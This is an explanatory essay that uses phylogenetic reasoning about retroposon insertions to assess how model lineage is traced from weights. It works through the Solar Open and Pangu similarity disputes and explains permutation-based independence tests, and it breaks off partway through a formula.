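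A shared retroposon can mislead even if it was inserted only once and never deleted. A new insertion starts in one animal and may take a long time to spread to the whole population. If the population splits before then, and one of the new populations soon splits again, chance determines which of the resulting species keep the insertion. Two species can then share it even though neither is the other's closest relative. Biologists call this incomplete lineage sorting. Kuritzin and colleagues estimate that the number of generations a neutral insertion needs to spread is four times the effective population size (roughly, the number of breeding individuals). With 20,000 individuals and 25 years per generation, as in humans, that is about two million years.

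Doronina and colleagues wanted to count insertions that had happened independently at the same site, so they chose whales whose lines had split far enough apart in time to make incomplete sorting unlikely. Sperm whales and pygmy sperm whales are each other's closest relatives, and their shared ancestral line lasted almost 12 million years. The researchers found 37 insertions that a bottlenose dolphin shares with only one of the two, 14 with the sperm whale and 23 with the pygmy sperm whale. They then examined the DNA on both sides of each insertion. If sorting or interbreeding had produced the match, this DNA should also group the dolphin with that whale. At 36 of the 37 sites, it grouped the two sperm whales together, as the accepted tree does, so those insertions had almost certainly happened twice.

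They put the frequency of repeat insertions at 0.18% for the first pair and 0.29% for the second, which is 7 to 18 times the rate in primates. The first figure comes from

14 / (7,782 + 36 + 14) = 0.18%

where 7,782 insertions were found only in the dolphin's line and 36 only in the sperm whale's. Nearly all of the denominator is therefore dolphin insertions. Counted from the other side, the sperm whale had 50 insertions that the pygmy sperm whale lacked, and 14 of those (28%) matched the dolphin. The sample is small and the counts come from different searches, so 28% is only rough. But a marker can be nearly free of homoplasy overall and still be risky for a particular comparison, especially when one of the lines has few insertions of its own. Over the whole data set the accepted tree won easily, with 1,035 of 1,197 insertions supporting it, even though part of the search had gone looking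 for conflicts.

### How many agreeing insertions are enough

Waddell, Kishino and Ota (2001), in *A Phylogenetic Foundation for Comparative Mammalian Genomics*, proposed a test for three species, or three groups, A, B and C. Suppose that all three lines split at the same moment, so that no two are closer to each other than to the third. Incomplete sorting can still leave an insertion in two of them, but it is equally likely to be A and B, A and C, or B and C. If a researcher predicts in advance that A and B are closest, the chance that *n* insertions will all agree with the prediction by luck is

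(1/3)<sup>*n*</sup>

The p-value is 33% with one insertion, 11% with two and 3.7% with three, so three agreeing insertions with none against are enough to pass the usual 5% standard. The grouping of whales with hippos passed with exactly three. A fourth insertion supporting a different pair would have made the result non-significant.

A researcher has to predict which pair the insertions will support before examining them. Otherwise, agreement on any of the three pairs would count as a success, so the chance of three insertions agreeing by luck rises to 11%, and four must agree to bring it below 5%.

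The number also depends on where the search starts. Kuritzin and colleagues calculate that three insertions are enough if researchers search all three genomes, but that they need five if they start from only one. A search that starts from A's insertions can't find any that only B and C share. Just two outcomes remain, each with a chance of one half, and

(1/2)<sup>4</sup> = 6.3%, (1/2)<sup>5</sup> = 3.1%

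so the fifth insertion is the one that gets below 5%. Their method can also detect old interbreeding between lines. Incomplete sorting should support the two wrong pairs about equally, whereas interbreeding tends to favor one of them.

More data doesn't always settle the order in which lineages branched. *Mosaic retroposon insertion patterns in placental mammals* used about two million sites to try to determine which placental mammals branched off first, and found significant evidence against every simple answer. Kuritzin and colleagues attribute the conflict to incomplete lineage sorting.

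Applying the rule of three to protein indels would be a mistake. The test measures only the risk from incomplete sorting, because Waddell and colleagues assume that insertions never happen twice at the same site. That assumption is close to true for retroposons in most comparisons, but for indels, repeat origins are also a serious risk.

### What a good marker needs

1. The site must be readable in every species under comparison, with conserved sequence on both sides. If the whole gene is missing, the species should count as missing data, not as lacking the marker. Zimenkov and Ushtanit objected to the LacI marker partly because bacteria often change their regulatory genes as they adapt to new surroundings.

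2. The change should be hard to repeat and hard to undo. Length helps, and so do details that a second event would be unlikely to copy, such as the inserted letters themselves. A small change that natural selection might favor is a poor choice.

3. An outgroup must show which form is older, unless the kind of marker settles that by itself, as retroposons do.

4. The gene or stretch of DNA around the marker should have the same history as the species. A tree built from the surrounding sequence can reveal a transfer, or an insertion that happened twice.

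5. The sample should include many species, especially those near the edge of the group, and more than one strain of each. With a single genome per species, nobody can tell a trait of the species from a quirk of one strain. Researchers should publish the exceptions along with sensitivity and specificity.

6. Several independent markers should agree. Researchers should fix the markers and the grouping in advance, and report every marker that disagrees.

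## What it means for one model to descend from another's weights

Model B descends from model A if someone obtained some of B's weights by copying A's, whether or not they changed them afterward. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, write one generation of fine-tuning as

*θ*<sub>B</sub> = FT(*θ*<sub>A</sub>, *D*, *c*)

where *θ*<sub>A</sub> stands for A's weights, *D* for the new training data and *c* for the training settings. The important part is that FT takes *θ*<sub>A</sub> as its starting point. Weight descent also covers pruning, quantization and merging, which Ogawa and colleagues' formula leaves out.

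This is a claim about history, so it doesn't depend on how similar A and B are now. It also leaves out some relations that other definitions include. Google's licence for its Gemma models, the *Gemma Terms of Use*, counts a model as a derivative if someone trained it on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generators, counts distilled models and version updates as family members. A distilled student can therefore breach a licence, or belong to a "family", without containing any copied weights.

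Other sources use definitions close to weight descent. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists four relations a model can have to its base: finetune, adapter, merge and quantized. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works only on top of a base model. The adapter file alone contains no copied weights, but the base and adapter together descend from the base. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) call two models related if they share a weight ancestor, and unrelated if one is a student trained from fresh weights on the other's outputs.

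Two models can share a brand name or design without one descending from the other's weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found no sign of shared weights between the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, although Meta made both. Playground v2, an image generator, has the same architecture as the older SDXL, but its developers trained it from scratch.

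### Hard cases

| Model B | Does B descend from A? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A lightly fine-tuned copy of A | Yes | Its training started from A's weights |
| A heavily retrained copy of A | Yes | Its training also started from A's weights, however much they changed later |
| A pruned version of A | Yes | The weights that remain came from A |
| A merge of A and another model | Yes, and from the other model too | Both parents' weights went into it |
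| A model that reuses some of A's layers | Yes, in those layers | Its other layers have a different origin |
| A sibling of A, where both are fine-tunes of C | No | Both descend from C, and neither is a copy of the other |
| A model trained on A's data from a different random start | No | The two share data but no weights |
| A model trained from A's random start on different data | No | They share only the numbers A had before it learned anything |
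| A distilled student of A with a fresh random start | No | The student learned from A's answers, not its weights |
| A distilled student of A that started from A's base, C | No, but it descends from C | Its copied weights came from C |

Llemma, a mathematics model, descends from Llama 2 despite heavy retraining. Its developers started from Code Llama, itself a fine-tune of Llama 2. According to Zhu and colleagues, Llemma was trained on 750 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words) than Llama 2, an increase of 37.5%.

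The drawback of a historical definition is that a model can still be a descendant when no visible trace of its descent remains. Chen and colleagues tried to trace image generators to their base models from the images alone. They succeeded for 551 of 576 sets of images from lightly changed descendants and merges, but for only 1 of 360 sets from models that had been heavily fine-tuned for a particular style, even though those models are equally descendants.

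Descent ends if no copied weights remain. Zhu and colleagues took a fine-tune of Llama 2 and replaced part of one layer with a new part that started from random weights and learned to imitate the old one. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers, so the rest of the model was still a copy each time. If someone replaced every part of a model this way, the result would be a student distilled one piece at a time.

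A model can also be made by both pruning and distillation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) mentions that Meta made its two small Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1 and then distilling knowledge into the pruned models. Zhu and colleagues matched the 28 layers of the larger model to layers among the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. That model is both a descendant and a student, so evidence of distillation doesn't rule out descent.

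It is better to say that a merged model descends from every parent, and to report each parent's share, than to require a minimum share. In one test, Thakur and Khoury counted a merge as related to a model only if that model supplied at least half of the blend. This rule makes scoring easy, but under it an equal merge of three models would descend from none of them.

The shares can be misleading too. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, point out that the parents of a merge are usually fine-tunes of one base. Let *C* be the base's weights, and let *a* and *d* be the changes that fine-tuning made in the two parents. Blending the parents gives

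*α*(*C* + *a*) + (1 − *α*)(*C* + *d*) = *C* + *α* · *a* + (1 − *α*) · *d*

If *α* is 0.1, the merged model contains all of the base but only a tenth of the first parent's changes to it. An investigator could easily show that the merged model belongs to the base's family and still miss the first parent.

When a model reuses only some of another model's layers, descent can differ from one part of the model to another, so a claim of descent has to name the layers it covers. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, for example, took some of its layers from Mistral 7B and the rest from elsewhere. With partial copying, the usual rule that a descendant's descendant is also a descendant can fail. If model B copies only its first four layers from model A, and model C copies only B's last four, then C descends from B but has nothing from A.

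A true finding of relatedness is most likely to lead to a false accusation when the two models are siblings. Thakur and Khoury's score is the same whichever model comes first, so it can't distinguish a parent and child from two siblings. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a tie when a model matches two close relatives about equally well, which can happen when a fine-tuned model is compared with versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral 7B.

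Two models can have the same training data and still be unrelated. According to *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), changing only the starting weights is enough to make models trained on identical data produce distinguishable text.

Two models that start from the same random weights could share a lasting feature even though neither descends from the other. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random text to untrained language models and found that each strongly favored certain tokens. Which tokens a model favored depended on the seed, the number that determines which random weights a program generates. They report that these biases persist through training. Two developers could start from the same weights without copying, because the same program run with the same seed can generate the same weights.

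A student model that starts from the same base as its teacher is probably the easiest to misjudge. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model, C, into a product called A. A rival downloads C and trains it on A's answers. The rival's model resembles A in its weights, because both came from C, and in its behavior, because it learned from A. Someone who saw both similarities might well conclude, wrongly, that the rival had copied A's weights.

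### How far the comparison with biology goes

Fine-tuning resembles vertical inheritance. The fine-tuned model starts with all of its parent's weights, and any model fine-tuned from it inherits its changes too. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares this to Lamarck's idea that parents pass on what they acquire during life. Biologists rejected that idea, but it is trivially true of models because training changes the same weights that are copied to the next model.

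The changes are also less random than mutations. Laufer and colleagues found that models' recorded traits tend to change in one direction, such as from handling many languages to handling only English. Useful traits will therefore often be homoplasies, meaning that models share them without having inherited them from a common ancestor.

Merging resembles hybridization, except that a hybrid plant inherits each gene whole, while averaging weights dilutes the changes each model contributes. Gilestro compares merging to blending inheritance, the old theory that offspring are an average of their parents. Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that under blending, each cross would halve a rare new trait until it vanished. Similarly, a change found in only one of four equally averaged models shrinks to a quarter of its size, and to a sixteenth if the result goes through another such merge. A CSI can't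 shrink this way because it is either present or absent. Merges that stack whole layers also avoid the dilution.

Distillation loosely resembles lateral gene transfer, but it passes on behavior without copying the weights, whereas a gene transfer moves DNA. Reusing a layer is a closer match, because the layer brings its own history into the new model, as a transferred gene does. Gilestro instead treats retraining on a single parent's output as asexual reproduction. That suits Gilestro's question of which abilities survive over many generations, since abilities can pass through outputs, but it would be wrong for tracing weights.

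Unlike the ancestors of a species, a model's ancestors are often still available. Biologists have to reconstruct the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans, but anyone can download Llama 2 and compare it directly with its descendants. Old models can also be merged with their own descendants, which creates loops in the family diagram that a tree can't represent. In one of Gilestro's experiments, lines of models that repeatedly merged with their ancestors from three generations back ended with 66% accuracy, against 27% for lines that merged with contemporaries.

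### Many trees instead of one

The biggest difference between organisms and models is that all known organisms share an ancestor, while two models trained from separate random starts do not. A CSI places a species within a single tree, where all species are related more or less closely.

In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) drew on Darwin's tree of life but represented model descent as a forest of separate trees. Each tree has a base model at its root, and every other model in it has exactly one parent. They also assume that models with different architectures belong to different trees. The small Llama 3.2 models are a counterexample, because they were pruned from a model with a different shape.

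Having many trees changes which features are useful. Biologists work within one tree, where they discard ancestral traits such as the lizard's four legs. But suppose base model C has an arbitrary feature *x*, left over from its random initialization, and its descendants inherit it. If model B also has *x*, that is evidence that B belongs to C's family rather than to another family or to none. Any inherited arbitrary feature can provide this evidence, however old it is.

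To place B within the family, an investigator needs a derived feature. Suppose A, a fine-tune of C, acquired another arbitrary feature, *y*, during its own training. If B has both *x* and *y*, it probably descends from A, not directly from C. An investigator who has C's weights can check that C lacks *y* instead of inferring the older form from an outgroup.

Ogawa and colleagues use a derived feature of this kind. Fine-tuning a model raises the probability it assigns to the fine-tuning examples, and models fine-tuned from it inherit some of that increase. If A trained on a set of legal questions, its children should assign those questions a higher probability than C does. A sibling of A might have trained on the same questions, however, so the marker is much better if the data was private.

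### The argument in five premises

Suppose that A and B share a feature. To conclude that they share a weight ancestor, an investigator needs five premises. (To conclude that B descends from A, the feature must also have arisen in A.)

1. The feature is arbitrary, meaning that nothing about the model's task, design or training data favors it over the alternatives. The order of a layer's hidden units, the intermediate numbers that it calculates, is a good example. Ten units can go in 3,628,800 different orders, and if the next layer reads them in the matching order, the model's outputs stay the same. The premise is false if separate developers keep arriving at the same feature because it is useful or because their data leads to it. The rifampicin indels are a biological example.

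2. The chance of the feature arising twice is small and known. Finding it in many unrelated models would show that the chance isn't small. Knowing the chance takes a large enough sample of unrelated models. Thakur and Khoury compare a suspect's score with the scores of *n* unrelated models, and the lowest p-value this can give is 1/(*n* + 1). With seven unrelated models that is 1/8, or 12.5%, even if the suspect's score is far higher than all of theirs. Other assumptions can justify a smaller figure, but then those assumptions need testing too.

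3. The feature survives later training. To test this, researchers can fine-tune, prune and merge a model that has the feature and see whether it disappears. If it often does, a suspect without the feature could still be a descendant. Finding the feature would remain good evidence of descent, as long as the other premises hold.

4. The feature does not pass by other routes. A student with a fresh random start might pick it up from its teacher's answers, or two developers might get it from the same data or the same random seed. One clear case would prove that such a route exists, and the investigator would then have to rule it out or estimate how often it operates. This premise is much safer for the order of hidden units than for a habit of phrasing, which a student can learn from text.

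5. Nobody has removed or forged the feature. Someone hiding a copy could edit the feature out, and someone making a false accusation could plant it. An accuser could even download B's public weights, fine-tune them and present the result as an older original. The premise is false in a particular case if records or an earlier copy of the model reveal such an edit. If researchers show that removing or planting the feature is cheap, an investigator can't simply assume that nobody did it.

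The first and last premises are hard to satisfy together. The order of hidden units is good evidence because it doesn't affect what the model does, but for the same reason anyone can shuffle the units without making the model worse. The best marker would be arbitrary when it arose but harmful to change afterward. CSIs that have become important to their organisms may come close to this.

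## Similarities that independently trained models also show

The argument for descent assumes that two models are unlikely to share the feature by coincidence. In two public disputes, an accuser measured a very high similarity between two models and concluded that one had started from the other's weights. In both cases, the accuser or other researchers later found equally high similarity between models with no known connection.

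### The Solar Open accusation

South Korea's science ministry runs a competition to build a national AI model. Entries must be trained from scratch, not from another model's weights. On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, who heads the startup Sionic AI, claimed that one of the five entries, Solar Open 100B from the Korean company Upstage, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to KoreaTechDesk, the evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights.

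Every layer of a network uses a step called LayerNorm to keep its intermediate numbers at a manageable size. LayerNorm rescales the numbers and then multiplies each one by its own weight. The weights all start at 1, and most stay positive as training changes them. In Solar and GLM, each LayerNorm step has 4,096 weights, which can be treated as a vector, an ordered list of numbers that defines a direction in space.

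Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The trouble is that a list of positive numbers of roughly equal size always points in roughly the direction of (1, 1, 1, ..., 1), whatever its details. Take two short vectors:

*a* = (1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0)

*b* = (0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0)

To get the cosine, multiply the matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the two vectors' lengths:

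cosine = 3.99 / (√4.02 × √4.02) = 0.993

Now subtract each vector's average, which is 1.0 for both. That leaves (0, −0.1, 0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1, 0, 0). The cosine of these centered vectors is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

correlation = −0.01 / (√0.02 × √0.02) = −0.5

The vectors look nearly identical by cosine similarity almost entirely because they share an average. Their deviations from that average tend to run in opposite directions.

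The same thing happens with longer vectors. If two vectors have no correlation at all, their cosine is

cosine = 1 / √((1 + *v*<sub>a</sub><sup>2</sup>)(1 + *v*<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup>))

where *v* is a vector's standard deviation (the typical distance of its entries from their average) divided by that average. If *v* is 0.23 for both, the cosine is 0.95. So a cosine of 0.95 is compatible with no shared pattern whatsoever.

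### The accuser's second look

Sionic AI came to the same view. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* repeated the comparison with centered vectors and added INTELLECT-3, which is a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently.

| Pair | Raw cosine | Correlation after centering |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |
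| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By the original measure, Solar is more similar to Microsoft's model than to the model it supposedly came from. After centering, only the real parent and child still match. The other correlations, 0.01 and 0.02, are about what chance produces, since the correlation between two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers is typically within about 0.016 (1/√4096) of zero.

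The re-analysis also compared Solar's layers with GLM layers in different positions, a useful check because it needs no third model. If Solar were a fine-tune of GLM, its tenth layer should resemble GLM's tenth layer much more than GLM's thirtieth. The average raw cosine was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for layers in different positions. The average correlations were 0.013 and 0.011, respectively.

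The near-zero correlation is strong evidence against the original accusation, which was that Upstage had fine-tuned GLM, but weaker evidence against a disguised copy. INTELLECT-3 is only one descendant, and its LayerNorm weights had barely changed. Fine-tuning altered more than 90% of the values in the first three layers, but less than 10% in each layer from about the thirteenth on. Its match of 1.00 therefore shows that the pattern survives light fine-tuning, but not how much would survive months of further training. Someone hiding a copy could also shuffle the model's internal units, which would reorder the LayerNorm weights and bring the correlation close to zero. Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm weights alone can't settle the matter.

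Upstage had already answered publicly on January 2, when its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and saved checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, started high and fell gradually, as it does when training begins from random weights. Such records can establish a model's origin in a way that no similarity score can. Kim also said that high cosine similarity between LayerNorm weights is normal in unrelated models, and the Phi comparison supports this.

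Another of Kim's arguments was weaker. Digital Today reports Kim saying that the disputed weights make up only about 0.0004% of Solar, and that the other 99.9996% is therefore completely different from other models. The first figure is right. Solar has 48 layers, each with two LayerNorm steps of 4,096 weights, and 48 × 2 × 4,096 is 393,216 weights out of 102.6 billion. But Ko's comparison hadn't covered the rest of the model, so it could not show that the rest was different. KoreaTechDesk instead gives 0.0004% as the share of weights that matched, which is a different claim. The small share also doesn't make LayerNorm weights useless as evidence, since a conserved signature indel is a tiny fraction of a genome too.

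The ministry said that it would put Solar through an additional round of verification before its mid-January evaluation.

### The Pangu accusation

The other dispute began six months earlier and involved a more careful measurement. On June 30, 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. On July 4, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen2.5-14B, which Alibaba had released openly. Qwen2.5-14B is a dense model, meaning it uses all its weights for every token. Huawei had allegedly used upcycling, which turns a dense model into a mixture of experts by reusing its weights.

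The paper, by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, compares the attention weights, which control how a model draws on earlier parts of a text. Each layer has four tables of them, known as query, key, value and output. The method has four steps:

1. For each table in each layer, calculate the standard deviation of its weights. This gives one number for how widely the weights are spread.
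2. String these numbers together in layer order. The result is a curve for each kind of table, running from the first layer to the last.
3. Rescale each curve so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the two models have different numbers of layers, stretch the shorter curve to fit.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two models' curves.

For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for the query tables, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Among the twelve models Yoon and colleagues used for comparison, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also checked some known descendants, including Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba's team had upcycled from a dense model. Its curves remained very similar to its parent's. The feed-forward weights, which make up most of the rest of each layer, also had similar curves in Pangu and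 Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon and colleagues call the chance of such a match arising independently extremely low, but they do not calculate it.

Huawei denied the claim the next day. Its Noah's Ark Lab said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy survived.

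### How high unrelated models score

The case against Huawei depended on the background of 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. If such models rarely exceed 0.7, 0.927 is remarkable. But most of the models Yoon and colleagues studied belonged to the Qwen family, so the comparison included few models from other developers.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, ran HonestAGI's measure on 27 pairs of models that different developers had trained independently. The scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.956, and 15 of the 27 were above 0.7. Five were at least as high as the Pangu score:

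| Independently trained pair | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0.956 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | 0.952 |
| Yi 6B and DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0.933 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B | 0.931 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B and Mistral 7B | 0.928 |

Every pair that scores below 0.7 includes either Google's Gemma or Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates. Among the other six models, the lowest score is 0.745 and five of the fourteen pairs reach 0.927, probably because these models have similar designs. The background for this measure therefore depends on which models are compared. An accuser who compared a suspect mostly with Gemma and Falcon would think 0.927 was extraordinary, even though it would look fairly ordinary in a comparison with Mistral and DeepSeek.

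Unrelated models can still have matching curves under HonestAGI's measure. It subtracts the average, which avoids the mistake in the Solar case, but a curve has only one point per layer, usually a few dozen in all, and neighboring points tend to have similar values. If training usually makes the weights more spread out toward the end of a network, any two curves will rise together. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 have a correlation of 0.98 just because both go up. A shared trend of this kind is a homoplasy, and it would affect all four attention curves at once, so four high correlations are much weaker evidence of shared descent than four independent markers would be.

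The measure is still informative at the top of its range. Chen, Shang and Liu tested 20 pairs in which one model was a fine-tune of the other, and all scored at least 0.997. No pair without a shared base scored above 0.986. On these data, a score of 0.927 is far below the scores of ordinary descendants and within the range of unrelated pairs.

HonestAGI could reply that Pangu isn't an ordinary descendant. Huawei reported training it on 13 trillion tokens, and that much further training might well lower a copy's score from 0.997 to 0.927. This is a fair reply, but it leaves the measure much less able to distinguish descendants from unrelated models. Even if every heavily retrained descendant scores at least 0.927, five of the 27 unrelated pairs do too, so a score this high is at most 27/5, or about five times, as common among descendants as among unrelated pairs. With only the six similar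 models, the ratio falls to 14/5, or under three. These figures are rough because all 27 pairs come from just eight models, and those models are about half the size of Qwen2.5-14B. A larger model usually has more layers, and a longer curve should be somewhat harder to match by accident. The score is therefore weak evidence for HonestAGI's claim, but it doesn't clear Huawei, since a descendant could also score 0.927.

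Bin Adil and Aamir use the Pangu dispute to argue that similarity scores should be reported with the background range for unrelated pairs. They say people argued over the bare 0.927 for days until someone compared it with that range. But the range, 0.3 to 0.7, was HonestAGI's own, and reporting a range is not enough if the pairs behind it are a poor comparison. A score can be interpreted only against its distribution over unrelated pairs that resemble the suspect pair in design, size and depth. Bin Adil and Aamir partly meet this requirement, because their tool measures the background on its own database, which includes deliberately difficult cases such as OpenLLaMA, a model with the same shape as Llama but trained separately.

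The size of a score is no guide to how surprising it is. Chen, Shang and Liu also tested HuRef, another measure based on attention weights. On the same 27 unrelated pairs, 26 of the HuRef scores were between −0.10 and 0.09. A HuRef score of 0.4 would therefore be much more unusual than a 0.93 on HonestAGI's measure. But the remaining pair, Llama 2 and DeepSeek LLM, scored 0.385, for no obvious reason. A researcher who had tested only the other 26 would have put the ceiling for unrelated models at about 0.1. (Fine-tunes scored at least 0.996, so even this outlier is nowhere near them.)

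### Shared designs, code and tokenizers

Accusers in both disputes also pointed to similarities outside the weights, which are easier for the public to understand but say less about descent.

Shared design is the weakest of these markers, because developers publish their architectures and competitors read them. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) says that Upstage kept its arrangement of experts close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. For each token, Solar chooses 8 of 128 experts and adds one that is always active. Upstage first tested parts of this arrangement on a smaller prototype. Solar therefore resembles GLM because Upstage imitated a published design, which contains no trained weights. The two models also differ in some places. For instance, GLM's first layers are dense, while Solar uses experts in every layer.

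A different architecture doesn't rule out copying, though, because upcycling and pruning both change a model's architecture while keeping its weights. The fact that Pangu is a mixture of experts and Qwen2.5-14B is dense therefore didn't refute HonestAGI's claim. A shared architecture can make copying easier, because weights from one model fit directly into another of the same shape.

Code can provide much better evidence of copying, but only of the code itself. According to Zhang (2025), Huawei's released code for Pangu still contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The line has no function in the program and nobody would write it by accident, so it is very strong evidence that part of Huawei's code came from Alibaba's. Huawei more or less agreed, saying that it had used other developers' open-source code and labeled it as the licences require. But code and weights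 can have different origins, since anyone can run newly trained weights with borrowed code. As with lateral gene transfer, the marker shows where the transferred part came from, not the whole. The copyright line does show that Huawei's developers worked with Qwen's files, which makes the accusation somewhat more plausible than it would be with no known contact.

Upstage faced a similar complaint about source code and licence notices. Kim replied that the company had used parts of a public Hugging Face codebase so that Solar would run on common software, and had since corrected the wording of the credit. This code is for running a finished model, so it also isn't evidence of where the weights came from.

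A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Kim said that GLM's vocabulary had about 150,000 entries and Solar's had 196,000, with about 80,000 in common. Kim put the overlap at 41% and said that tokenizers from the same family typically share more than 70%.

The 80,000 shared entries make up 41% of Solar's vocabulary and 53% of GLM's. Because Solar's vocabulary is larger, the overlap by Kim's measure could not have exceeded about 76% even if Upstage had copied every GLM entry and then added its own. The 70% figure is a fair comparison only if it comes from vocabularies that differ in size by a similar amount. A fair comparison also requires overlap figures for tokenizers that different companies built separately, since any two that learned from large amounts of English text will share thousands of common words. Still, an overlap of 80,000 entries out of a possible 150,000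 rules out the claim that Upstage reused GLM's tokenizer unchanged.

Even a completely new tokenizer wouldn't rule out copied weights. Yoon and colleagues noticed that Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B have different tokenizers, and guessed that Huawei had kept Qwen's weights and given random starting values to the embeddings (the lists of weights that represent each token inside the model) of any new tokens. They offered no evidence for this, but anyone with both models' weights could test it. If the guess is right, tokens in both vocabularies should have more similar embeddings in Pangu and Qwen than in unrelated models, unless Huawei's later training erased the resemblance.

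## Markers of descent in a model's weights

LayerNorm weights and the spread of attention weights were poor markers because training pushes unrelated models toward similar values. A better marker would be a feature that training does not push in any particular direction. The order of a model's hidden units is the best-tested feature of this kind and the closest equivalent to a conserved signature indel.

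### The order of hidden units

Each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part, which takes in a list of numbers and calculates thousands of hidden units from them. It then multiplies the units by outgoing weights and adds up the results. Suppose a tiny layer has four hidden units with the values 5, 0, 2 and 1, and their outgoing weights are 1, 3, −1 and 2. The output is

5 × 1 + 0 × 3 + 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 5

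Now reverse the order of the units, but let each one keep its own weight:

1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) + 0 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 5

A sum is the same in any order, so a model works equally well however its units are arranged.

The order of the units in each layer of a model comes from its random initialization. Before training, the units in a layer differ only in their random starting weights, and these differences largely determine what each unit learns to do. With a different random start, a unit with a similar function could be anywhere in the layer. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in small steps, none of which swaps two units, so a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order.

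Suppose an investigator pairs each of the four units in a layer of model A with the most similar unit in model B. Four units have 24 possible orders. If the models are unrelated, all 24 are equally likely, and the chance that unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on is 1 in 24. The chance that this happens in three layers is

(1/24)<sup>3</sup> = 1/13,824

The number of possible orders for each layer can be multiplied together because reordering one layer's units doesn't affect the other layers. Real layers are far larger. Each layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units, and the number of possible orders for one layer has almost 40,000 digits.

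No order works better than another, so nothing comparable to the rifampicin indels can occur here. But models descended from the same base normally share the same order, so the marker can identify a model's family but not its place within that family.

### An exact test of independence

Zhu and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test. Its null hypothesis is that two models started from independent random initializations. The test treats only the initialization as random, so sharing training data or distilling one model into fresh weights does not make two models dependent.

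A p-value requires knowing how similar two unrelated models would be. HonestAGI estimated this from a sample of other models, which turned out to be a poor comparison for Pangu. Zhu and colleagues instead make the comparison out of model A itself:

1. Make many copies of A, and shuffle the hidden units of each copy at random.
2. Measure how similar each copy's weights are to B's, position by position.
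3. Rank the real A among its shuffled copies.

If A and B are independent and there are 99 shuffled copies of A, the real A has exactly a 1 in 100 chance of being the most similar to B. Initialization draws every unit's starting weights in the same way, so a shuffled start was just as probable as the real one. Standard training methods also treat all units alike, so shuffling the start and then training gives the same model as training first and shuffling afterward. Each shuffled copy is therefore a model that A's developer was just as likely to have produced, and an unrelated B is equally likely to be most similar to any of the 100 models.

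The proof holds no matter how B's developer trained B, so an accuser can test a rival's model without trusting the rival's account of it. The rival must trust the accuser's account of A, however, because the proof would fail if, for example, A's training had used a different learning rate for each unit according to its position. If someone fine-tuned A and then shuffled the result, the test would probably miss the relationship, but the risk of accusing an innocent developer would not increase.

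Shuffling is a slow way to get small p-values, since reaching one in a million takes 999,999 copies. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a faster calculation. For each layer, they compute the cosine similarity between every unit in A and every unit in B, and find the one-to-one matching with the highest total. They then calculate the Spearman rank correlation, which measures how closely the matching preserves the original order:

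*r* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*<sup>2</sup> / (*h*(*h*<sup>2</sup> − 1))

Here *h* is the number of units, and *d* is the difference between a unit's position in A and its partner's position in B. Suppose the matching pairs units 1, 2, 3 and 4 of A with units 2, 1, 3 and 4 of B. Two of the differences are 1 and the others are 0, so *r* is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Four of the 24 possible orders give an *r* of at least 0.8, so the p-value is 4/24, or about 17%. In a layer with 11,008 units, a correlation of only 0.05 would have a p-value below one in ten million.

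The last step combines the layers by Fisher's method. It adds up the logarithms of the layers' p-values,

*X* = −2 Σ ln *p*

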